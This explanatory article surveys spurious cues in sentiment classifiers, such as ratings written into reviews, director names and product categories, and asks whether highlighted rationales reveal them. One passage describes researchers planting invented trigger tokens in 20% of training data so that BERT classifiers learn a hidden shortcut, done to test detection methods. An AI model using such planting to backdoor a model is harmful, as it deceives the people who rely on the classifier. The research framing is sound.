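# Spurious cues in sentiment classifiers, and whether extracted rationales expose them

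## What are sentiment classifiers, spurious cues and rationales?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, usually as positive or negative. The text is most often a review of a film, a product or a hotel. Businesses run these classifiers on customer feedback. Researchers like them as a test bed because reviews typically come with star ratings, which let researchers label high-rated reviews positive and low-rated ones negative without paying anyone to read them.

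Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn a text into numbers and perform a long series of arithmetic operations on them using adjustable constants called parameters. During training, the network assigns each labelled review a probability of being positive, a formula measures how far that probability is from the label, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce this error. Nobody writes down what makes a review positive. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, distinguish the function the developer has in mind, which is too complex to write out, from the one that training finds. Infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one training finds.

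To score the classifier, the developer sets some labelled reviews aside before training and counts how many of these held-out reviews the trained classifier labels correctly. This method assumes, as Bell and Wang spell out, that the held-out reviews come from the same distribution as the training reviews. Usually both come from the same website and the same years. So a feature that happens to accompany the positive label in the training data also accompanies it in the held-out data, and a classifier that relies on that feature scores well there.

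### Cues and shortcuts

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" would then appear more often in positive reviews, so counting how often each word occurs with each label would not distinguish them. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

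"Pizza" is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that correlates with a label in a dataset but is not what makes a text positive or negative. A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained model has based on a spurious cue, such as "if the text mentions pizza, answer positive". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) define a shortcut as a rule that one does not expect to keep working if the data shifts even slightly.

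Eisenstein's toy grammar generates reviews of pizza and sushi, with a number α between −1 and 1 that sets how strongly dish and sentiment are correlated. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two remaining combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. A classifier that simply labels pizza reviews positive and sushi reviews negative therefore has accuracy (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.8, that is 90% on both training and held-out reviews. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, with α = −0.8, the same classifier is right only 10% of the time, and testing it on more held-out reviews from the first population would not reveal this.

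Bastings and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They enlarged two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity by 20% each, adding artificial examples in which newly invented tokens determined the label. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) Classifiers built on the language model BERT and trained on the altered data gave the label indicated by the planted tokens in at least 99.7% of the cases in every artificial test set, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance. On the ordinary test sets, however, training on the altered data lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from about 93%. A developer who saw only the ordinary score could not have told which classifier had the shortcut, because the planted tokens never occur in ordinary test reviews. A natural cue is even harder to notice because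 it also occurs in the held-out reviews and raises the score.

### Correlation, use and mistake

Statements about spurious cues tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a feature correlates with the label in the data, that a particular trained model uses the feature, and that using it is a mistake.

The first claim can be checked just by counting, but it is weak by itself. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, arguing that context can always reverse what a word contributes. Eisenstein replied that individual words correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so this criterion covers nearly every word, including "amazing". A word can also be relevant without correlating with the label. For example, a dataset's positive reviews might be split equally between "was delicious"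 and "wasn't disappointing", and its negative reviews between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often under both labels, but swapping it for "disappointing" always flips the label.

This last example also shows that "spurious" is a less clear-cut term than the pizza example suggests. "Wasn't" does not make a review negative, but the label depends on it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) divides spurious features into those that are irrelevant to the label and those the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A classifier that completely ignored a feature of the second kind would also be wrong.

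Counts from the training data cannot show whether a particular model uses a feature, because two classifiers trained on the same reviews may have learned different functions. The natural check is to alter the feature, leave the rest of the text alone and see whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test when the analyst believes that the altered property has no causal effect on the label. That belief depends on knowledge of the task, and Eisenstein's main conclusion is that "spurious" has no useful definition without such knowledge. In his example, the sentiment of a film review should not change with the names of the actors, even though some actors appear in better films.

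Whether a classifier is making a mistake depends on what it is for, and researchers judge this on different grounds. Bell and Wang sorted the reasons given in 287 machine-learning papers on the subject. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation fails to carry over to new data, in 104 that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that relying on it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). Only 12 relied on a formal causal definition. These grounds can lead to different verdicts on the same case. A human reader would certainly use a rating like "7/10" written into a film review, but a classifier that reads nothing else cannot judge a review without a rating. Bell and Wang also rightly complain that researchers who appeal to new data rarely specify which new data. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so researchers who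 make this objection need to say how the classifier will be used. Someone who will only sort reviews by the same pizza lovers might accept the 90% classifier, though all its errors would be on reviews by people who disliked their pizza or enjoyed their sushi.

### Two kinds of rationale

A rationale is the part of an input text presented as the reason for a label. Two quite different procedures produce rationales, and this invented review, labeled positive, illustrates both: "Ordered the pizza again. Slow service, but the crust was delicious."

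A highlighting method takes a trained classifier and, generally without changing it, scores each token for its importance to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these scores as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), one per token. The simplest method deletes each token in turn and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Without "pizza" the probability drops to 0.25, so "pizza" scores 0.70. Without "delicious" it drops to 0.70, a score of 0.25, and without "slow" it rises to 0.98, a score of −0.03. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes with a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. LIME, another common method, masks or removes many random subsets of words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's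 outputs. Sun's thesis lists further families of methods.

Attribution methods do not always agree, even on the same classifier and sentence. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film review in which the token "eastwood" receives the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from LIME and a second gradient method, and a middling one from a third. Someone who suspected that the classifier associated Clint Eastwood's name with a sentiment could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method they used.

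The second procedure builds the rationale into the model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the select-then-predict model, in which a selector marks each word of the review as kept or dropped and a predictor receives only the kept words. The two parts train together, and training favours selections that are short, consist of connected phrases and are sufficient to predict the label. Training never uses correct rationales. For the invented review, the selector might keep "the crust was delicious", or just "pizza" if that word is enough for the predictor to be right most of the time.

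The two methods therefore explain different things. Token scores are meant to show which words moved an existing classifier's prediction. A select-then-predict model cannot explain another classifier. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of such models as explaining the connection between a text and its label, independently of any particular model. In the pizza example, token scores address whether the classifier uses the word, while the selected text is supposed to show that the word goes with the label in the data. Selected text does guarantee that the dropped words never reached its own model's predictor. But the selector processes the whole review, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that its choice of span may depend on words it did not pass on.

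### Faithful and plausible

The literature calls a rationale faithful if it shows what the model actually used, and plausible if it looks like a good reason to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human judgement of a rationale therefore measures only its plausibility. A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, although every highlight would misreport what the classifier had used.

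For the detection of cues the two qualities pull in opposite directions. The possibilities for the invented review are these:

| | The rationale shows "pizza" | The rationale shows "delicious" |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier relies on "pizza"** | faithful and implausible: the shortcut is visible | unfaithful and plausible: the shortcut stays hidden |
| **The classifier relies on "delicious"** | unfaithful and implausible: a false alarm | faithful and plausible: no shortcut to find |

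A rationale that exposes a spurious cue should therefore be faithful and look wrong. Liu and colleagues give an example, which they call cherry-picked, of a select-then-predict model that rates a beer's appearance using a rationale that consists only of a full stop. The rationale accurately shows what the predictor received, but no reader would accept it as a reason for the rating.

A person looking at a rationale can tell which column of the table applies, but not which row. An odd highlight may reveal a spurious cue or may be an error of the highlighting method, and a sensible one may hide the classifier's use of a shortcut. Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to come from other tests. Sun describes the usual ones, which are to delete the highlighted words and see whether the classifier's confidence falls, or to keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same. Neither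 is decisive, because a review with words removed may be unlike any in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove strictly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Comparing a rationale with one marked by people cannot show what the classifier relied on. Sun treats agreement between the two as a proxy for plausibility, and the table shows why. When the classifier relies on "pizza", the rationale that reveals the shortcut has no overlap with what a person would mark, while the rationale that hides it overlaps perfectly. Liu and colleagues reasonably use the overlap for a different purpose, to judge whether a selector has found the text that actually bears on the label.

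### The datasets

Most of the experiments use one of five sources of reviews.

| Dataset | Texts | Typical length | Label | Rationales marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 20 tokens | positive or negative, in balance | none in the planted-token experiments |
| IMDB | full film reviews | about ten times SST-2 | positive or negative, in balance | none in the planted-token experiments |
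| BeerAdvocate | beer reviews | about 145 words | star ratings for each aspect, often reduced to positive or negative | yes, on 994 reviews |
| HotelReview | hotel reviews | about 150 tokens | positive or negative on location, service or cleanliness | yes, on 200 test reviews per aspect |
| Amazon reviews | product reviews in many categories | from a line to several paragraphs | star ratings, often reduced to positive or negative | not as a rule |

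Most research on select-then-predict models uses BeerAdvocate. Its roughly 1.5 million reviews rate appearance, smell, palate and taste separately, but Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings, so praise for a beer's smell is a fair predictor of a high appearance rating. They also prepared a version with such correlations removed, which Liu and colleagues use. The human annotations in the original collection record which aspect a sentence discusses, not which words justify the rating. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, 923 of the annotated reviews for appearance are positive and 13 are negative, so a rationale score on that set almost entirely reflects performance on positive reviews. The annotated hotel reviews are split about evenly between the two labels.

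## Which words and phrases mislead sentiment classifiers?

### Ratings written into reviews

Many film reviewers end with a score such as "7/10". Researchers often take the sentiment labels from reviewers' scores, as in *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early paper on sentiment classification, so a score left in the text is nearly a copy of the label. *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005) removed explicit ratings from its film reviews before using them, but the reviews in the IMDB dataset still contain ratings.

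*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives evidence that a classifier uses these scores. The method, MiCE, uses a separate language model, the editor, to search for a small edit to a review that flips the classifier's label. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model in the same family as BERT, and labelled 95.9% of IMDB test reviews correctly.

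To train the editor, the researchers use the classifier's gradients to rank the tokens in a review by how much they matter to the classifier's prediction. They blank out the top 20% to 55%, put the label in front and train the editor to restore the missing text, which teaches it which wording goes with which label. They then blank out the important parts of a new review, put the opposite label in front and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways. The classifier, which stays fixed throughout, scores each version. A binary search looks for a small amount of blanked-out text that is enough to flip the label. If no version has flipped it yet, the three most promising go into another round. On 5,000 IMDB reviews, the search flipped every prediction and changed 17% to 19% of the words on average.

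Some reviews needed far less. One praised the acting, the characters and the storytelling of a film set in the Second World War and ended with "7/10". Changing this to "4/10", and nothing else, turned the prediction negative. To see whether this was a pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and looked for tokens that the editor removed or inserted unusually often, given how common they are in the reviews. These were the top five in each direction:

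| Change of prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |
| negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |

Nine of the twenty are numbers. Ross and colleagues conclude only that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. They are right to be cautious, because the 902 edits were selected as cases where a small change was enough, and such cases are likely to involve scores. The search also does not check whether part of an edit would have been enough, so another word edited along with a score may be what changed the prediction. The editor had also learned from the same dataset which scores go with which label, so its tendency to edit numbers partly reflects the data. The "7/10" edit has none of these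 problems, but it is from a single review.

A more direct test is to change only the rating in a review. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) does this with 100 IMDB test reviews that all contain a rating. It either deletes the rating, replaces it with ten minus the original, or sets it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones. It then uses the rating as a known cue for judging highlighting methods.

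### Names and places

Steven Spielberg's name is the standard example of a spurious cue in film reviews. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) measured it by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word, on sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" and "animated" received large positive weights, and the name of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, received a more strongly negative weight than "failure". These weights show that the model uses the words, because it adds a word's weight to the sum every time the word occurs.

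To separate such words from real sentiment words, Wang and Culotta paired sentences that used different words in similar contexts. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its closest match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone called Kevin, and both sentences were positive. They estimated each word's effect by averaging the difference in label over its pairs. The estimates were poor where no close match existed, so they combined them with other measurements and with human judgements. Their annotators judged 90 of 264 strongly weighted words in the film reviews to be spurious, and 119 of 219 in reviews of Kindle books. Removing suspect words raised the classifier's score by up to 20% on film sentences where the cue was misleading, such as complaints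 about a Spielberg film, but lowered it by about as much where the cue had helped.

*Towards a science of human stories* describes a 2017 finding that a word-counting classifier relied heavily on words specific to its training reviews, including the names of actors.

There is less evidence that neural networks rely on names than the fame of the Spielberg example suggests. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) opens with two illustrations: a classifier gives a positive label to a sentence that calls Spielberg a great storyteller who disappointed this time, and a negative label to praise of the New York subway. The paper's method finds shortcuts by comparing word importance across datasets. In SST-2, the leading shortcuts that it found and people then confirmed were ordinary words: "recycled", "seal", "sitcom",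 "longest" and "fallen". The paper also shows predictions that flip when a near-synonym replaces a word. The prediction for a favourable review of a remote control changed to negative when "ipod" replaced "iPhone". Replacing "bread" with "loaf" also flipped a prediction, but it produced the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", and the classifier may have reacted to the broken English.

### Why training favours these cues

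A hypothetical dataset shows why a classifier would learn to follow the rating in a review. Half of the reviews are positive and half are negative, and each contains a rating and some sentiment words. The rating agrees with the label in 98% of reviews, and the sentiment words, taken together, agree with it in 85%. Given the label, errors in the rating and errors in the sentiment words are independent.

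The usual training formula penalises a classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a classifier that simply adds up evidence, the weights that minimise this penalty are the log-odds that each feature is right:

- rating: ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.89
- sentiment words: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

The classifier adds a feature's weight to a sum s if the feature points to "positive" and subtracts it if the feature points to "negative". The probability of a positive label is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The rating has a weight of 3.89 and the words have a weight of 1.73, so if both point to "positive", the probability is 99.6%. If the rating is good and the words are bad, s is 3.89 − 1.73 = 2.16, and the probability of a positive label is still about 90%.

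That confidence is correct on this dataset. On average, the rating and the words disagree in 164 of every 1,000 reviews, and the rating is right in 147 of those. The classifier's accuracy is 98%, the same as it would get from the rating alone, because the words change how confident it is but never change its answer.

The rating also slows the learning of everything else. At the start the classifier gives each label a probability of 50%, so its probability for the correct label is 0.5 short of certainty. The average push on the words' weight is 0.35, which is this shortfall times 0.70, the share of reviews in which the words are right minus the share in which they are wrong. Once the rating has its full weight, the average shortfall is only 0.039 and the push drops to 0.027, about a thirteenth of what it was. In an additive classifier, the words' weight will still reach 1.73 in the end. A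 neural network that has to learn hundreds of sentiment words separately, and that stops training after a few passes through the data, could learn them less well than if the reviews had contained no scores.

Real reviews are less tidy than this example. Many have no score, and the two kinds of evidence do not fail independently, since a lukewarm review tends to have both a middling score and mixed wording. But the same arithmetic applies to names, which is how "Seagal" can outweigh "failure". A director who appears in 20 positive sentences and 4 negative ones would get a weight of ln(20 / 4) ≈ 1.61 from just 24 sentences, nearly as much as all the sentiment words in the example combined.

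### Is a rating spurious at all?

Ross and colleagues treat the rating in a review as an artifact of the dataset. One can object that the reviewer wrote the rating, and that it states their opinion more plainly than any other part of the review. This objection doesn't apply to a director's name, which doesn't state an opinion.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* compares such cases using two quantities. For a given feature and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in a text with that label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature into a text with a different label would change the label to the given one. Both are averaged over the contexts in which the feature might appear, and the paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. The film title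 "Titanic" scores zero on both, apart from odd cases such as a review that compares another film to it. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Under this definition of spuriousness, nearly every feature is somewhat spurious, so the paper suggests treating a feature as genuine if its sufficiency is high, even if it is below one.

For a rating written in the review, both numbers depend on what the label means. If the label is the star rating stored on the website, editing the digits in the text cannot change it, so "7/10" is as irrelevant as "Titanic". If the label is what a reader would conclude from the text, the digits matter, at least in a short or ambivalent review. Adding "10/10" to a neutral paragraph would make most readers call it positive, but adding it to a harsh one would look like sarcasm.

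The written rating is extremely informative about the label, but it is harder to judge whether the label would stay the same if the rating changed. Eisenstein notes that the direction of cause and effect in such tasks is often unclear, since an annotator may derive the label from the text, or the writer may have produced the text with the label already in mind. In the second case, the test is instead whether the feature would change if the label did. For example, a reviewer who had disliked the film would have written a lower score but the same director's name.

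The director's name is therefore a spurious cue under every definition, but the rating is spurious only if the label means the stored stars and someone could edit the text afterwards. As with the pizza classifier, the objection to relying on ratings depends on the intended use. A company that wants to sort posts without scores should do what Pang and Lee did.

The "4/10" edit shows that the prediction depended on the score, but a negative label for that review is not clearly wrong, since a person who gives a film four out of ten has usually not enjoyed it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues that dependence on a necessary feature is a fault only when the model ignores the other features it needs. Testing for that would require keeping "7/10" and rewriting the rest of the review, and the result would then depend on how it was rewritten. The paper reports a similar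 problem in a task about whether one sentence implies another, where many shared words suggest that it does. On pairs where this was false, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set also required grammar that was rare in the training data, so the shared words do not fully explain the low score.

### Synonyms, styles and subjects

A cue need not be a particular word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, divide cues into three classes with seven types:

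- **Occurrence:** a single term, any of a set of synonyms, or any member of a category such as cities
- **Style:** formal or casual language, or the manner of a particular author
- **Concept:** the mere mention of some subject, or the opinion expressed about a different subject

Researchers planted each type of cue in training data. For the occurrence and style cues, they used Yelp reviews. The word "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. The synonym version used 15 expressions, such as "frankly speaking". For the category cue, an opening sentence said the review was written in a particular country or city, and countries were paired with high ratings. The test reviews named places that were not in the training data, so a model could exploit this cue only by recognising whether a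 place was a country or a city. For the style cues, the language model Llama 2 70B rewrote reviews in a formal or casual style, or in imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

The data for the concept cues were beer reviews labeled by palate rating. In one version, good palate ratings came with text about aroma and bad ones came with text about appearance, regardless of what that text said. In the other, each palate review came with an aroma review of the same rating.

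Every model was then tested twice, once with the cue distributed as in training and once with the pattern reversed or rearranged. The table gives the drop from the first test to the second in points of macro F1, a score out of 100 that weights all rating levels equally. The drop would be near zero for a model that did not use the cue.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
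|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Synonyms (Yelp) | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Category (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Author's style (Yelp) | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Subject mentioned (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion on aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

BERT (2018) learned all seven cues. Zhou and colleagues describe the Llama models of 2023 and 2024 as more robust than BERT but not immune. That holds for most rows, though Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than BERT on formal language and on opinions about aroma. Llama 2 13B had the largest drop in the table, but the researchers do not mark it as statistically significant, so it may come from unstable training. Larger models were not consistently more robust, since the 7B model had a smaller drop than the 13B model in every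 row. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may also be better at picking up subtle cues, which would fit Llama 3's results on style.

A2R, one of three tested methods designed to resist shortcuts, is a select-then-predict model that chooses whole sentences. Its score fell by only 0.4 points with the category cue, probably because the place name was in its own sentence, which the selector could leave out. Its score fell by 36.2 points, more than plain BERT's, when the cue was an author's style, which runs through every sentence.

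The cues in these experiments were unusually strong. When Zhou and colleagues made them less regular, the drops generally shrank. They also acknowledge that rewriting by a language model may have changed the true rating of some middling reviews.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues in unaltered reviews. A language model read training texts without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text. They used statistical tests to narrow these to ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB. When a pattern was present, the odds of its associated label were on average about five times as high. They then had one language model edit the pattern out of reviews while preserving their sentiment, had another check the edits, and measured how much a BERT classifier's prediction changed.

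Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and the classifier depended on none of them. The average change in probability was 0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. The same procedure confirmed nine out of ten patterns for BERT on a sentence-pair task, so it can detect a shortcut when there is one.

All the patterns for sentiment were groups of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent" or "stupid" and "crap". Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words correlate with the label by expressing what the task measures. A classifier that reads the rest of the review should not change its answer when an edit replaces "superb" with other praise. The experiment used one small model and a single training run, and it did not test ratings or names. The procedure favours patterns that occur in many reviews, so it would have been unlikely to pick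 out a director mentioned in two dozen sentences.

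## How do product categories and topics become cues?

The word "blender" is neutral, but it identifies a review as one about kitchenware, which can change the predicted label in two ways. Kitchenware may get a larger share of positive reviews than other products, so that any mention of a blender makes a positive label more likely. The product may also change what other words imply, since "quiet" is praise for a blender but a complaint about a loudspeaker.

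In an additive classifier like the one in the rating example, a difference in the share of positive reviews changes the sum's starting value, while a difference in what words imply changes the weights of individual words.

### Different shares of positive reviews

Suppose that 80% of kitchen reviews and 40% of toy reviews are positive. Suppose also that a lukewarm sentence, "It does the job, I suppose", occurs in 5% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, whatever the product. The sentence then favours a negative label by two to one. These invented numbers give the following counts for 1,000 reviews of each kind:

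| | Kitchen | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 800 | 400 |
| Negative reviews | 200 | 600 |
| Positive reviews with the sentence | 40 | 20 |
| Negative reviews with the sentence | 20 | 60 |
| Share positive among reviews with the sentence | 40/60 ≈ 67% | 20/80 = 25% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. For kitchenware, the odds of a positive review start at 4 to 1, and the sentence halves them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. For toys, they start at 2 to 3 and fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. A classifier that has learned these proportions will label the same sentence positive in a kitchenware review and negative in a toy review.

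Both probabilities are correct for this data, and ignoring the category would make the classifier less accurate. Across the two categories, the sentence occurs in 60 positive and 80 negative reviews. Without the category, the classifier does best by calling all 140 negative, which is right 80 times (57%). With the category, it is right 100 times (71%). So using the base rate is correct if the aim is to predict star ratings and the new reviews have the same shares of positive and negative as the old ones.

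It becomes an error when the shares change. Suppose a faulty kettle reduces the positive share of kitchen reviews to 40%. People still use the lukewarm sentence in the same way, so a review containing it now has a 25% probability of being positive, but the classifier still gives 67%. In 1,000 new kitchen reviews the sentence occurs 80 times, the classifier labels all 80 positive, and 60 of those labels are wrong. A developer who knows the new share can correct this without retraining, by dividing the classifier's odds by the old starting odds and multiplying by the new ones: 2 ÷ 4 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. The correction works only while the sentence still favours a negative label by two to one.

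A classifier that relies on base rates can give misleading results even if those rates don't change. A shop that uses it to compare departments would count the same lukewarm sentence as praise in one and as a complaint in the other. If customers wrote identical reviews of kitchenware and toys, the old difference between the departments would still appear in the results. If the label is meant to record what a reader would conclude from the text, identical wording should get the same label.

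The product category changes the predicted label only when the review's wording leaves the sentiment in doubt. In an emphatic review, the category still shifts the probability but not the label. For example, when the wording favours a negative label by 50 to 1, the probability of a positive label is 7% for kitchenware and 1% for toys, so the classifier labels both reviews negative.

### Words that change sides

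Research on moving sentiment classifiers between products predates current neural models. In *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) observed that people express sentiment differently about different types of product, and that labelling reviews for every type would be impractical. So they adapted an existing algorithm, structural correspondence learning, to carry a classifier from one type to another. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) still listed poor performance on new domains among the main limitations of sentiment analysis. A drop in accuracy on a new product does not reveal its cause, because the share of positive reviews and the use of words may both have changed.

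Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, ruled out the first cause by training a separate logistic regression on Amazon reviews from each of five categories. Each training set had 200,000 reviews, half with one star (negative) and half with five stars (positive), so the category carried no information about the label within each set. All five classifiers reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on new reviews from their own category.

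In automotive reviews, "fit" predicted negative sentiment because customers mention fit when a part does not fit, while few praise a part for meeting this minimum requirement. "Problems" predicted positive sentiment through phrases like "no more problems". "Minutes" predicted positive sentiment for automotive products, as in "5 minutes to install", and negative sentiment for pet products, as in "broke within minutes".

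As another invented example, suppose "minutes" occurs in 4% of positive and 2% of negative automotive reviews, and in 1% of positive and 3% of negative pet reviews. Its weight is then ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69 in an automotive classifier and ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10 in a pet classifier. In an equal mixture of the two categories, it occurs in 2.5% of both positive and negative reviews, so its weight is zero. An additive classifier trained on the mixture therefore cannot use the word, while an automotive classifier applied to pet reviews treats it as evidence of a positive review when it is evidence of a negative one. Correcting the base rate would not fix either problem, because the labels are already balanced.

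A neural network can avoid this loss by giving "minutes" a different effect depending on the words around it. The rule it learns may depend on words that identify the product ("minutes" near "leash") or on words in the statement itself ("minutes" near "broke"). Only the second kind of rule is likely to work on a new product.

Whether "fit" counts as a spurious cue is debatable. Qu and colleagues consider it a valid feature because it also predicts the label in new automotive reviews, and removing it makes the classifier significantly worse. But part of its weight comes from how they prepared the text. They removed stopwords, very common words that on most lists include "not", so "did not fit" became "fit", and that word had to signal the complaint by itself. A model that reads whole sentences has less need to treat "fit" as a sign of a complaint, but the study did not test one.

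The researchers also showed 300 people four of these puzzling words each, and asked which sentiment each word predicted and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Without any help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, and both chose correctly and accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time, the same rates that guessing would produce.

Some other participants saw a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews. They gave more correct answers, but they did not find the chart more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no help, and they were no better at describing situations in which someone would use the word that way. Seeing fifty sample reviews, half of them positive, did not significantly improve participants' judgement of the sentiment. Participants did best with the chart plus either examples or typical phrases.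 Some participants worked out the reason in general terms; one wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

A person who checks rationales for spurious cues and sees "fit" highlighted in a negative review may well suspect a fault in the classifier, even though the word reflects a real habit of reviewers. People may also make the opposite mistake and accept a word that is not good evidence. The study could not measure this because every word that participants saw was strong evidence, so someone who accepted everything would have got a perfect score on that question. Qu and colleagues warn that people may accept a feature because of numbers alone, without understanding it.

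### Topics within reviews

Reviews within a category cover different topics, and a topic can shift the starting odds just as a category can. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied twelve such topics, which they call concepts. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who planted cues in Yelp reviews.) They used Amazon shoe reviews, IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews in which people had marked the topics. GPT-3.5 marked the topics in the other three sets. In a check on the topic of service in CeBaB, it matched the human labels 90.4% of the time.

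Their measure of bias compares accuracy on reviews that mention the topic with accuracy on reviews that don't, separately for each label. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of positive film reviews that mention music and on 90% of other positive reviews, a difference of +5 points. On negative reviews, it is right 83% of the time when they mention music and 90% otherwise, a difference of −7 points. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points towards positive. With five rating levels, the measure averages such differences over all pairs of levels. Most of this bias doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because the gain on one label offsets the loss on the other.

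The researchers fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Llama 2 7B, by training them further on labelled reviews. They trained each model once on the original reviews and once on a skewed set in which every review that mentioned the topic had the same kind of label. The table gives the bias in points, where negative numbers mean a bias towards negative labels.

| Topic (label kept in the skewed set) | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, skewed | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, skewed |
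|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size (negative) | 2.1 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −7.7 |
| Shoes: colour (positive) | 1.4 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Shoes: style (positive) | 11.6 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| IMDB: acting (positive) | 3.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| IMDB: comedy (positive) | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| IMDB: music (positive) | 12.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Yelp: food (positive) | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Yelp: service (negative) | 2.4 | −3.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
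| Yelp: price (positive) | −0.3 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| CeBaB: food (positive) | −0.7 | 14.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| CeBaB: service (positive) | −0.3 | 13.1 | −3.4 | 3.1 |
| CeBaB: ambiance (positive) | −0.9 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Skewing the data moved DistilBERT's bias in the expected direction for every topic except music. Its bias moved by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 1.8 for Llama 2. The difference in model size may not fully explain this gap, since the researchers trained all of DistilBERT's parameters but only a small added set for Llama 2. DistilBERT's average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic also fell, from 79.4% to 74.3%. Some of that loss may be due to having less training data, because the researchers made the skewed sets by deleting reviews.

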